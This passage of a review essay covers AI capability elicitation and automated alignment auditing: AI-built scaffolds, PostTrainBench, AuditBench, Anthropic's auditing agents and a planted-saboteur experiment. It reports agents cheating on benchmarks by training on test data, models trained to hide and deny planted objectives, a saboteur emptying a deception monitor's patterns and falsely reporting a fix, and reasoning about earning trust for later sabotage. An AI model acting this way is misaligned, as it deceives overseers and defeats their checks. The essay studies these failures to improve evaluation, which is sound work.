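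This mainly measures how old the tested models are, and it relies on estimated test dates for most papers. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.5 points. The audit's findings on settings are more directly relevant to elicitation. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, which lets them work through a problem at length before answering, but only 21% of the full texts on such models mention whether it was on. Readers of the rest can't tell whether a failure came from the model or from the settings.

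Small shortfalls in a test can also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine choices, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning mode. If each choice preserves 90% of the model's performance and their effects are independent, the test shows 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of what the model can do. In practice the choices interact, and a good one can make up for a bad one.

Professional evaluators have known about the problem for years. METR found in 2024 that, on certain agent tasks, changing the elicitation could matter much more than changing the model version. It now treats its published results as lower bounds. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of how long a task AI can complete, and did less tuning for the others. New models come out every few weeks or months, so few testers could do that much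 work for each one.

### A model that writes the scaffold

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, gave this work to AI. A "builder" model wrote a scaffold for a weaker "target" model, usually GPT-5.4-mini. The target had to answer 3,900 questions from four benchmarks about what people know, believe and want, such as where someone will look for an object that another person moved while they were out of the room. Each run went as follows:

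1. The builder received a file of rules, a sample program for calling the target, and 195 validation questions with their answers.
2. It wrote a scaffold. It could use any mix of prompts, ordinary code, rules for sorting questions by type, and checks on the format of answers.
3. It ran the target in this scaffold on the validation questions, studied the mistakes and revised the scaffold. The rules told builders to use these runs sparingly, and the median builder used five.
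4. It submitted a finished program. A person then ran the program once on the hidden questions, with no further changes by the builder.

The target's weights stayed the same throughout. The table gives the share of questions that GPT-5.4-mini answered correctly, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Set-up | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 48.8% |
| Scaffold that GPT-5.4-mini built for itself | 65.6% or 70.6%, depending on the coding software |
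| Average of all AI-built scaffolds | 76.3% |
| Average for the best builder, GPT-5.5 | 87.5% |
| Best single run | 91.2% |
| Scaffold designed by people | 93.9% |

All 57 runs with this target beat the plain prompt. Many also beat the larger GPT-5.4, which scored 61.9% without a scaffold. Validation scores were on average only two points higher than final scores, so the builders did not simply fit their scaffolds to the few questions they could see. Scores depended on the builder and how much reasoning it did while writing the scaffold. Extra validation runs made little difference.

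In the row on self-built scaffolds, the target model gained 17 to 22 points without help from a stronger model. This is encouraging for inspectors, who will seldom have a stronger model than the one they are testing. But a sandbagging model might also build its own scaffold poorly.

#### Whose ability the score measures

In the best run, code and rules answered 86% of the questions without calling the target. In another run, which scored 87.9%, they answered practically every question. The target contributed almost nothing to that score, which measures how well the builder understood the questions. Across the runs, scaffolds that used code for more of the work tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72).

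Qian and colleagues consider this a legitimate skill on the builder's part, and it is one for a company that wants good answers from a cheap model. But it makes the score hard to use as a measure of the target. By the standard Greenblatt and colleagues set for prompts, such a scaffold resembles the French–English dictionary because it supplies the ability instead of bringing it out.

Whether that matters depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone planning an attack doesn't care which component provides the capability, so it makes sense to test the whole system when assessing misuse risk. But a tester who wants to know how much danger the target adds should run the same scaffold with a much weaker model in place of the target. If the score hardly drops, restricting the target would achieve little.

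#### Where the gains stopped

On one of the four benchmarks, the wording of a question usually makes clear whether the person saw the change, and the best builders wrote code that answered almost every question correctly. Progress was slower where they couldn't reduce the problem to rules. On questions about nested beliefs (what one person thinks another person thinks, and so on), the eight strongest scaffolds got nearly 100% right at the simplest level but only 70% at the deepest. They also had trouble working out people's goals from ambiguous actions.

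A stronger target model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gained less. Its average score rose from 76% to 87%, and nearly all of that gain came from the benchmark that code could solve. Every builder lowered its score on at least one of the other benchmarks. Testers should therefore include the plain prompt in their tests and use whichever set-up gives the best result. They should also build several scaffolds, because different ones corrected different mistakes.

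### Agents that fine-tune other models

The UK exercise showed how much more a tester can learn by training a model than by prompting it. Agents can also train models, but less reliably. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small model that had only been pretrained and a benchmark on which to improve it. The agent had internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. It received no training data or starter code and could use any method, as long as it didn't train on the test questions or submit a different model. The study used four models and seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science, code, the use of software tools, writing and health advice.

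The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. A later version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. The companies that made the small models had released their own trained versions, which scored 51.1%.

With a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, the small models scored 18.1%. Most of the agents fine-tuned them for hours and got lower scores. Rank and colleagues think much of the early improvement comes from teaching a model to give its answers in the right format, which a prompt can also do. A tester who assumed that fine-tuning by an agent always beats a good prompt would have underestimated these models.

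The agents did best on narrow tasks with a clear score. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to write correct commands for other software 89% of the time, against 67% for Google's own version, which has to be good at many other things. Agents were also improving fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored only 9.9% overall, so agents at the end of 2026 can probably do much better than the ones tested.

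#### Cheating

Some of the agents raised their scores by breaking the rules. An AI judge that read their code flagged 23 cases in which test questions, or material derived from them, had got into the training data. Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, accounted for 12 of these in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Some agents downloaded the test and trained on it. Others copied test questions into their scripts as "synthetic" examples, and in one case Opus 4.6 renamed the functions but kept the problems the same. After several failed training attempts, an agent running Kimi K2.5 submitted a model that others had already trained.

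Another agent noted early on that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service. Hours later it did so anyway, probably because the rule was no longer in the text it could see. Nobody had prompted any of the agents to cheat.

Rank and colleagues gave each flagged run the score of the untrained model, so the averages leave out the cheating that the judge caught. The judge may have missed some cheating and may have flagged some honest runs. For a tester, undetected cheating is worse than a failed attempt, because a model that has memorized the answers can score well on a task it can't do, while a failed attempt leaves the estimate of the model's ability too low, as it was before.

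Keeping the final questions away from the agent would prevent most of this. Qian and colleagues did so, but the PostTrainBench agents could find the test questions online.

### Tests that AI writes

Both experiments started with a benchmark that people had written. If AI could also write the tests, evaluators could cover many more abilities. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* with EvalAgent, a system that Amazon's cloud division built on the coding assistant Claude Code. EvalAgent reads an agent's source code and records of the agent at work, selects what to measure, and writes a program to measure it.

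Researchers tried EvalAgent on 20 agents, with two sets of instructions for each. An attempt succeeded if the test program ran the first time and gave meaningful results. EvalAgent succeeded in 65% of attempts. The same assistant succeeded in only 30% when it planned and wrote the tests without EvalAgent's written guidance, code templates and current software manuals. A single prompt to the model succeeded in 17.5%. An assistant that read only the source code succeeded in 60%, but some of its tests used stand-ins for the agent's real behavior.

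Many of the bad tests looked fine. The plan for testing a career adviser called for expert ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, but the program only checked for keywords. Another program graded a trip planner by searching its itineraries for any of 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" would have scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit. Other programs misread the records and handled the resulting error by giving every agent a score of zero. In a test of dangerous abilities, such a program would make every model look safe. Testers can guard against this by first running each new test on a model known to have the ability.

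Three experts preferred EvalAgent's tests to those of the unguided assistant in 79.5% of comparisons. That shows the tests were better designed, but not that they measured the agents correctly, since there were no right answers to check their results against.

In *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) used AI to write harder questions for existing tests. Their evaluator agent studied a model's reasoning and its right and wrong answers, then wrote new questions aimed at its apparent weak points. A separate judge model rejected 40% to 70% of these questions as invalid or too easy. The evaluator found many questions in subjects such as contract law that the models of the time got wrong.

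Searching for a model's failures helps show where it is unreliable, but it also makes the model look weaker. Elicitation has a different purpose, because someone checking for dangerous abilities needs to see the model at its strongest.

### What a higher score proves

Suppose that s(e) is the score a model gets with elicitation method e. Let T be the set of methods the testers tried and A the set of all methods that anyone could use. Then

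max s(e) over T ≤ max s(e) over A.

The best test score gives a lower bound on a model's ability, but testers would need to know its full ability before calling it safe. If the scores are valid, each new method either raises the best score or leaves it unchanged. AI that builds scaffolds can therefore improve the lower bound, but it can't turn it into an upper bound. With password-locked models, researchers could compare a result with the score they got using the password, a reference point that ordinary models lack.

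When further search stops helping, that is some evidence that the two sides are close, and stronger evidence when the searcher is very capable. But automated search has leveled off too early before. On one of Qian and colleagues' benchmarks, which covers household actions, the best builder's scaffolds averaged 84%, while a human-designed scaffold reached 98% with the same target model. In PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.5 made little further progress after five hours of training small models, though their developers' own versions show that more training could improve them much further.

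Adding a safety margin to the score would help, but it's hard to know how large it should be. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, the margin would have had to be at least 29 points. For a test that few people have worked on, nobody has the data to set one.

People who want to misuse a model can build scaffolds too. They have no release date to meet, and they can copy whatever others publish or wait for models that build better scaffolds. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, the same target model's average score ranged from 56% to 88% depending on which model built the scaffold. A model that passes a test today could therefore become more dangerous when a new scaffold-building model comes out, even if its own weights don't change.

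A new model that refuses harmful requests may still write a scaffold that looks harmless. A misuser could then run that scaffold with an older public model whose safeguards they have removed. Often they wouldn't need to, because they could use the new model directly.

Evaluators have some advantages of their own. They may get a model before release, when the developer can still delay the release or add safeguards. A developer can also let them fine-tune the model, or give them a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, whereas customers may only be able to send prompts.

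Evaluators' most important advantage over attackers may be that they can score their attempts. Qian and colleagues' builders needed 195 questions with known answers to improve their scaffolds. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has no answer key, and finding out whether a step worked could take weeks in a laboratory. An evaluator with expert graders could search for better scaffolds much faster. The advantage mostly disappears in hacking, because an attacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked. A safety claim based on automated elicitation is therefore easier to defend for biology than for hacking, if the evaluator's questions resemble the real task.

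It is unclear how much official evaluators already use AI to build testing tools, because they have published little about it. In the UK exercise, AI agents helped read transcripts and a Claude model supplied the demonstrations, but the human testers decided what to train on. METR's published account of its scaffolds describes work done by engineers. Without figures on how much AI-built tools add to official tests, outsiders can't tell how large a gap those tests still leave.

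## Auditing agents that search models for hidden behavior

A test of ability has a task and a score, but it is harder to test for a behavior nobody has thought of, such as favoring one country in political advice or putting bugs into one company's code. Developers look for such behaviors with alignment audits, open-ended investigations of whether a model has objectives or habits its developer did not intend. The auditor tries one situation after another and follows up on whatever looks odd. This takes skilled people a lot of time, so developers have started giving the job to AI.

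### Four teams and a hidden objective

To test whether an audit works, researchers have to know beforehand what it should find. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They planted an objective in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and asked four teams to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, programs that imitate human judges by scoring a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there. They trained Haiku on AI-written documents, including news articles and paper abstracts, that presented these mistakes as real findings. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes.

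The other five served as a check. The model began to exploit these too without being trained to, and it also exploited new mistakes described in a prompt. It had therefore learned to do whatever reward models supposedly like, which is more general than 47 habits. Marks and colleagues use "objective" to mean behavior that is consistent with pursuing a goal across many settings, including new ones.

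At first, the model sometimes revealed its objective when asked. The researchers trained it to stop, partly by adding such disclosures to the list of things that reward models penalize.

Graders could score the audit because the objective was planted. They knew which behaviors the model had and what caused them, which they would not know for an ordinary model. Only the invented research on reward models connects chocolate in an omelette with an odd way of naming variables in a program, so an auditor who pointed to reward models had found the real explanation.

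To win, a team had to trace the model's behavior to the reward models' mistakes and list more than 90% of them. For the first three teams, the table shows how many hours they took to make the decisive discovery.

| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Features inside the model | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Features and forced openings | 31 |
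| 3 | Weights and training data, but no feature tools | Forced openings, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Not found | More than 70 |

Each time, the discovery was that about one in 10,000 of the pretraining documents the teams received described the reward models' mistakes. Team 1 used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that each tend to be active on a recognizable subject. One researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviors, looked at which features became active, and found one that led to the documents. Team 3 wrote the start of the model's answer for it, as if the model were privately listing things it should not mention. The model sometimes continued the list with "reward models", and the team soon searched the data for that phrase.

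Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that Team 1 could have found the same documents by simply searching the training data for texts on a similar subject. But the features did better when the starting point was a recipe with chocolate where it didn't belong, because a search found only more recipes.

Team 4, a group of researchers from outside Anthropic, identified less than 15% of the behaviors. It came close at times, as when the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, a tendency to tell others what they want to hear. But without the training data, the team couldn't rule out simpler explanations, such as that someone had trained each odd habit directly. The task was possible in principle, since Team 3 got its main clue just by querying the model.

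A foreign inspector could probably expect no more access than Team 4 had, so the team's failure is bad news for verification. But this is one failure, and the teams also differed in size and background. The game may also exaggerate the value of training data, because real data may contain no documents that describe what is wrong with a model.

### Anthropic's three agents

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. An AI agent can start again with no memory of the last attempt, so researchers can run it many times and measure how often it succeeds. In July 2025 Anthropic introduced three auditing agents in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*.

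The investigator agent receives a model and its training data and is told to find out what is wrong. It can chat with the model, search the data and look at the model's active features. It forms a hypothesis, tests and revises it, then reports a conclusion. In one run, the agent suspected from the features that a model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by asking the model for advice.

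In the game that the human teams had played, a single investigator won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first idea. Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and used another layer of AI to combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

Pooling helps because separate runs settle on different first ideas. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeded would be

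1 − 0.87ⁿ,

or about 50% for five runs and 75% for ten. But the agent that combines the reports still has to recognize the right one among many wrong ones. The pooled agents also did worse than the human teams with the same kind of access, all three of which won. And since Anthropic had used this game while developing the investigator, the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar case.

The second agent builds evaluations. A researcher gives it a description of a behavior, such as flattery, and it designs a test, writes the code, runs it and analyzes the results. Anthropic checked the tests on models with and without the planted behavior. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished the two, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors. Zhou and colleagues had no such check for EvalAgent.

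The third agent, a broad red-teamer, tries to provoke bad behavior of any kind. It holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and collects the worrying ones. It found seven of ten planted behaviors, but only by producing many transcripts for a person to review. Anthropic built this agent to audit Claude Opus 4 before its release.

Anthropic later released two public tools that divide the work similarly. Petri, from October 2025, starts with short written instructions called seeds. An auditor model expands each seed into a long conversation with the target model, playing the user and inventing the results of any software tools the target tries to use. Petri then scores and summarizes the target's behavior. Anthropic says a researcher can test an idea about a model this way with only minutes of hands-on work. Bloom, from December 2025, examines one chosen behavior in depth.

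### Fifty-six models that deny what they do

These agents had faced only a handful of planted behaviors, too few to show which tools an auditor needs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger collection of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. The behaviors include inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and becoming increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on.

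The researchers planted each behavior by training models either on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models to deny it, either using only examples of good denials or using a stricter method that also penalized confessions. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of attempts before denial training and about 2% after the stricter version. Combining these methods gives four models for each of the 14 behaviors.

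The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questioned a target until it had written 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and then named ten candidates for the hidden behavior. It succeeded if another model judged any of the ten correct. The researchers ran each of 13 tool configurations 16 times per target, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. The table shows the overall results for some of these configurations.

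| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, operated by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Transcripts and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the target raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own. Prefilling supplies the first words of its answer, as Team 3 did. In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes a varied batch of inputs, runs them on the target and gives the auditing agent the results.

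User sampling, in which the audited model writes the user's side of a conversation, was especially useful for a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. An agent limited to chat rarely tried claiming to work at Anthropic. With user sampling, the model produced users who introduced themselves as Anthropic staff, because its training conversations included many such users. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

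Tools that read or change the target's internal activity were less useful. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Team 1 succeeded quickly with such a tool, but the feature it found led to incriminating training data, and the AuditBench agent had no training data to search.

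How a model was trained affected the agent's success at least as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given mild denial training, but 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and given strict denial training. On the harder group, the best tool beat plain chat by only 2.1 percentage points, and most tools did worse than plain chat. A developer who tested an auditing tool only on the easier group would be far too confident in it.

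#### Evidence the agent couldn't use

Some tools that did well when the researchers examined their output directly gave the agent little or no help. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

Agents used the tools too little or used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it. When agents prefilled the target's response, they often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded versions did better because they produced many varied inputs without relying on the agent to think of them.

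Noisy tools also distracted agents. Models under honesty steering, which pushes their internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers, often reported faults they didn't have, and agents pursued these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Many of the summaries concerned high-stakes sabotage, because Petri's standard seeds do, but few of the planted behaviors were related to it.

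Finally, an agent could have the evidence and still not reach the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the answers that the test expects. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model's growing enthusiasm quite directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

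The first two problems may shrink as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 was far from the best model available even when the benchmark appeared. The third seems harder to fix, because checking a proposed hypothesis is fairly easy but the range of things that could be wrong with a model is enormous.

AuditBench also makes the agent's task easier by allowing ten guesses and including only models with hidden behavior. Without any honest models, its success rate can't measure false accusations. The UK exercise on sandbagging suggests that these should be measured, because testers wrongly accused all three honest models before they were able to train the models.

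### Saboteurs that don't hide

Another experiment, which did include innocent models, tested whether Anthropic's usual pre-release audit would detect a Claude model that worked against the company (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). Anthropic uses Claude to write research code, generate training data and help assess new models, so such a model could make its successors less safe.

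The researchers prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, all with added knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. Two were benign. To make the other three, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic, recorded what it did, and trained the three versions on the records with the instructions removed. One of the three also learned from documents in which Claude turns against the company after seeing it behave unethically. These three models deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers, mainly when the work was Anthropic's.

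An internal version of Petri then produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to study the results without knowing which models were which. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model.

Some of the evidence was blatant. In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur model to repair a crashing program that monitors AI outputs for signs of deception. The model made the functions that load the warning patterns return empty lists, then reported that it had fixed the program.

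The auditing agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had marked almost every incriminating transcript correctly, but the evidence against the other two was lost when it combined thousands of transcripts into a summary and average scores. All five models, including the benign ones, often behaved erratically, and a few clear cases of sabotage barely moved the averages. Bowman found those cases by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behavior. If the benign models had been as well-behaved as the Sonnet 4.5 that customers use, the scores alone would have exposed all three.

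Reporting an audit's results as an average can hide a rare, serious incident. This is a problem of reporting as much as of detection, and it may be easy to reduce by listing the audit's twenty worst transcripts.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from only three saboteurs. A method that catches half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight.

#### Why concealment changes the result

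Treutlein and colleagues call their three models overt because they did not train them to evade an audit. Each model sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain, and one such transcript is enough to show that a model is sabotaging its work. A more careful saboteur might write code that is only slightly worse than it could be. Each flaw would look like an ordinary error, so an auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks with what it is capable of, which raises all the difficulties of detecting sandbagging. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their auditing agents do this effectively.

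In one of their transcripts, the only evidence of a saboteur's hidden goal was its written private reasoning, without which the transcript would have counted in its favor. An employee pressed the saboteur to release another AI model outside the company without authorization. The saboteur checked the rule the employee had cited, found that it didn't exist, and refused. But in its private reasoning, it referred to a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, wondered whether the situation was a test, and noted that refusing might earn trust for later sabotage.

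The auditors also got confessions by reading such reasoning and by writing the start of the model's answers. Treutlein and colleagues warn that these methods may work only on models made in the same artificial way as theirs. They think the audit would probably have succeeded without them, because each saboteur also committed open sabotage. A model that concealed its aims would not sabotage openly, and confessions obtained from it might also be unreliable.

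The saboteurs were also easier to catch because some of their sabotage spilled over into programming work unrelated to Anthropic. The audit found examples even in models that committed blatant sabotage in less than 1% of ordinary customer coding work, so it can detect fairly rare behavior. But a model that committed sabotage only when it was certain it was in real use might give an auditor nothing to find, however many conversations the auditor ran.

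### Audits in system cards

In 2026, audits by AI became a regular part of Anthropic's system cards, the documents on testing it publishes with new models. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the method behind the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model can write the target model's instructions, simulate users and tool results, write the start of the target's answers, and rewind a conversation to try another approach. A separate judge model scores the target on about 30 kinds of behavior.

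Besides the audit, the assessment in the same Anthropic card includes reports from staff who tried the model, automated monitoring of its use, a review of training data, and tests by outside organizations. In its July card, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the automated audit, ahead of several earlier models on various measures.

Such a ranking helps show whether a new model flatters users more or misleads them less than the last one. It is weaker evidence about rare sabotage, because average scores failed to separate two of the three saboteurs from the benign models. Recent Claude models behave more consistently than the five models in that experiment, so a saboteur among them might stand out more. But it could still have a good average if its sabotage were rare enough.

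Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that an outside organization, the UK AI Security Institute, has also used Petri in its research. The release added 70 scenarios and measures to make tests harder for a model to recognize.

### What a clean audit supports

How much an audit that finds nothing should reassure anyone depends on how often it would have found a problem if there were one. Suppose that before the audit there is a probability p that a model has a serious hidden behavior. Let d be the probability that the audit detects such a behavior, and assume for simplicity that it never accuses a clean model. After a clean audit, the probability that the model has the behavior is

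p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If p is 10%, an audit that finds nothing lowers the probability to 6.7% at a detection rate of 35.5%, the figure for AuditBench's agent with chat alone. At 58%, the rate with the best scaffolded tool, the probability falls to 4.5%. At 22%, roughly the average for the hardest AuditBench models, it falls to 8%. An audit that detects 95% of hidden behaviors would lower it to 0.6%. The starting value of 10% is invented, but the comparison shows that an audit has to be very sensitive before finding nothing is strong evidence that a model has no hidden behavior.

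Auditing a model with a second, different method usually helps more than repeating the first. With chat alone, AuditBench's agent identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it identified the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. More runs will eventually reveal a behavior that an agent sometimes finds, but not one that its method never triggers.

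The value of d is probably high for open sabotage, as long as a person reads the worst transcripts, but nobody has measured it for a model that conceals its aims.

#### Planted and natural behaviors

All these detection rates are for behaviors that researchers planted, and natural ones could be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on a narrow set of examples changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. A bad tendency that developed over months of varied training might be more diffuse and leave less of a trace. The planted behaviors could also be described in words from the start, since someone had to write them down to train them.

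However, the researchers trained their models specifically to resist interrogation, which Marks and colleagues concede may be unrealistic. Most faults that arise naturally have not been protected by such training. A model that flatters everyone will also flatter an auditor, and AuditBench's agent reliably found flattery through ordinary conversation.

So the benchmarks are better for comparing auditing tools than for estimating what an audit of a real model has missed. Even the comparisons are uncertain, because the ranking of tools changed with how the researchers trained the target models.

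#### When the auditor and the model are relatives

In most of Anthropic's audits, one Claude model questions another, and a third may do the scoring. The scoring model might be lenient toward answers that resemble its own. The questioning model, or auditor, might not recognize a fault that it and the target both learned from similar training. In the worst case, a misaligned auditor might deliberately cover for a model with similar aims.

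According to *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic tested whether Claude models score a transcript more leniently when told that Claude wrote it. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, though older and smaller models showed more favoritism. The test measures bias toward a named author, so it doesn't show whether a judge misses faults that look normal to it regardless of who wrote the transcript.

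Using models from other companies is a better way to address shared blind spots. *Petri*, another page of that summary, describes an additional comparison with 362 scenarios, in which one Anthropic and one OpenAI model acted as auditors and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored the transcripts. Averaging the scores limits the influence of any one company's model, but it also dilutes a warning from only one of the three judges. For rare faults, it would make more sense to look at the transcripts where the judges disagree.

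Anthropic treats deliberate interference as a separate question. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment, partly because it has limited reliability on complex tasks. That reason becomes weaker as models become more capable. A June 2026 card from Anthropic also includes a section for Claude's review of the alignment assessment. Such a review may catch errors in the reasoning, but it is not independent evidence about whether Claude models are trustworthy.

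Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, and an auditor that won't act as a convincing criminal because of this training will underestimate what a target would do for a real one. *ANCHOR* (2026), which has auditors play malicious users of AI agents, reports that existing auditing systems either refuse this role or fail to get harmful results out of the target, which makes their estimates of catastrophic risk too optimistic.

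#### How much weight developers put on the audit

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses more than audits to argue that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely. It gives four grounds: the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad results, and an examination of how the company trained the models in question. The report addresses misalignment that appears only in particular contexts separately, claiming only that the expected harm is low. It lists among its limitations that such misalignment may be harder to find than the company expects.

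That division fits the experiments. Thousands of varied sessions are very likely to expose a fault that shows up in most conversations, but a model that favors one company's staff can pass as normal until an auditor happens to say they work there.

Evaluation awareness makes the second kind of fault more concerning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reported high scores for such awareness in 43% of audit transcripts but did not estimate how it changed the model's behavior.

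An audit can also miss things because the auditor never looked at them. Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that an AI-run search for models that had reached the internet during tests overlooked a set of transcripts, one of which contained a further break-in. The company noticed the gap while collecting transcripts to share with METR. An inspector who receives only the developer's conclusion that an audit was clean cannot find such a gap. To check the conclusion, the inspector would need the list of scenarios, the transcripts with the worst scores, and enough access to run some scenarios the developer didn't choose.

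## Automated researchers that develop alignment fixes

If an audit shows that a model flatters its users, researchers still have to train the flattery out of it. They normally try a training method, test the result and try again. In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents took on this work. The results are among the best measurements so far of what Scher and Thiergart's "automated researchers" can do.

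An alignment fix changes a model, but outsiders learn nothing about the model from it, so it is not a verification mechanism. The experiments are still relevant to verification because agents find a good fix by trying many versions and keeping the ones that score best, and they could improve a test in the same way. The experiments also show how agents cheat to get a better score.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

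The first experiment, from April 2026, concerned how to get the best out of a strong model with only a weaker one to teach it, a problem that an inspector might also have. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion weights and a student with 4 billion. In the main task, the teacher judged which of two chatbot replies was better, and the student learned from these judgments. A good method gets the student to use what it already knows instead of copying the teacher's mistakes.

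The score was the share of the gap between the two models that a method recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best score − teacher's score)

The student's best score is its score after training on correct answers. Greenblatt and colleagues' formula for password-locked models has the same form, but uses the locked model's score instead of the teacher's.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing code and findings, and recovered 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still did almost three times as well as the two researchers.

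The methods worked less well elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. Anthropic also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. This test covered only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so it may be weak evidence about the others. But Anthropic also concluded that the agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they are given.

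### The loop and the score

The second experiment, published in August, was broader. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten undesired behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behavior they chose a small public model, with between 2 and 7 billion weights, that had plenty of room to improve. The agents then repeated a loop:

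1. **Read.** Before the loop began, four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. Five research agents running Claude Opus 4.8 consulted the survey, searched the web and looked at one another's results.
2. **Propose.** Each agent chose a method and described it in a short paper before it had any results, so that it couldn't adjust the explanation afterward. A monitoring model read the code and rejected anything that broke the rules.
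3. **Train.** The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one powerful AI chip.
4. **Test.** A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posted the result on a leaderboard. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions.

A run ended after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stopped rising. The rules banned using benchmark data. They also banned copying good behavior from Claude or any larger model, since the aim was to find methods that work without a better-behaved model to imitate.

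For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the "safety gap" the method had closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If training raises a model's score from 40 to 91 out of 100, the method has closed (91 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 51/60, or 85% of the gap to a perfect score. The percentage doesn't show where the model started, since a rise from 80 to 90 and a rise from 20 to 60 both close half the gap. The top of the scale in the April experiment was a score the student had actually reached, but here it is a perfect score, which a small model may be unable to reach.

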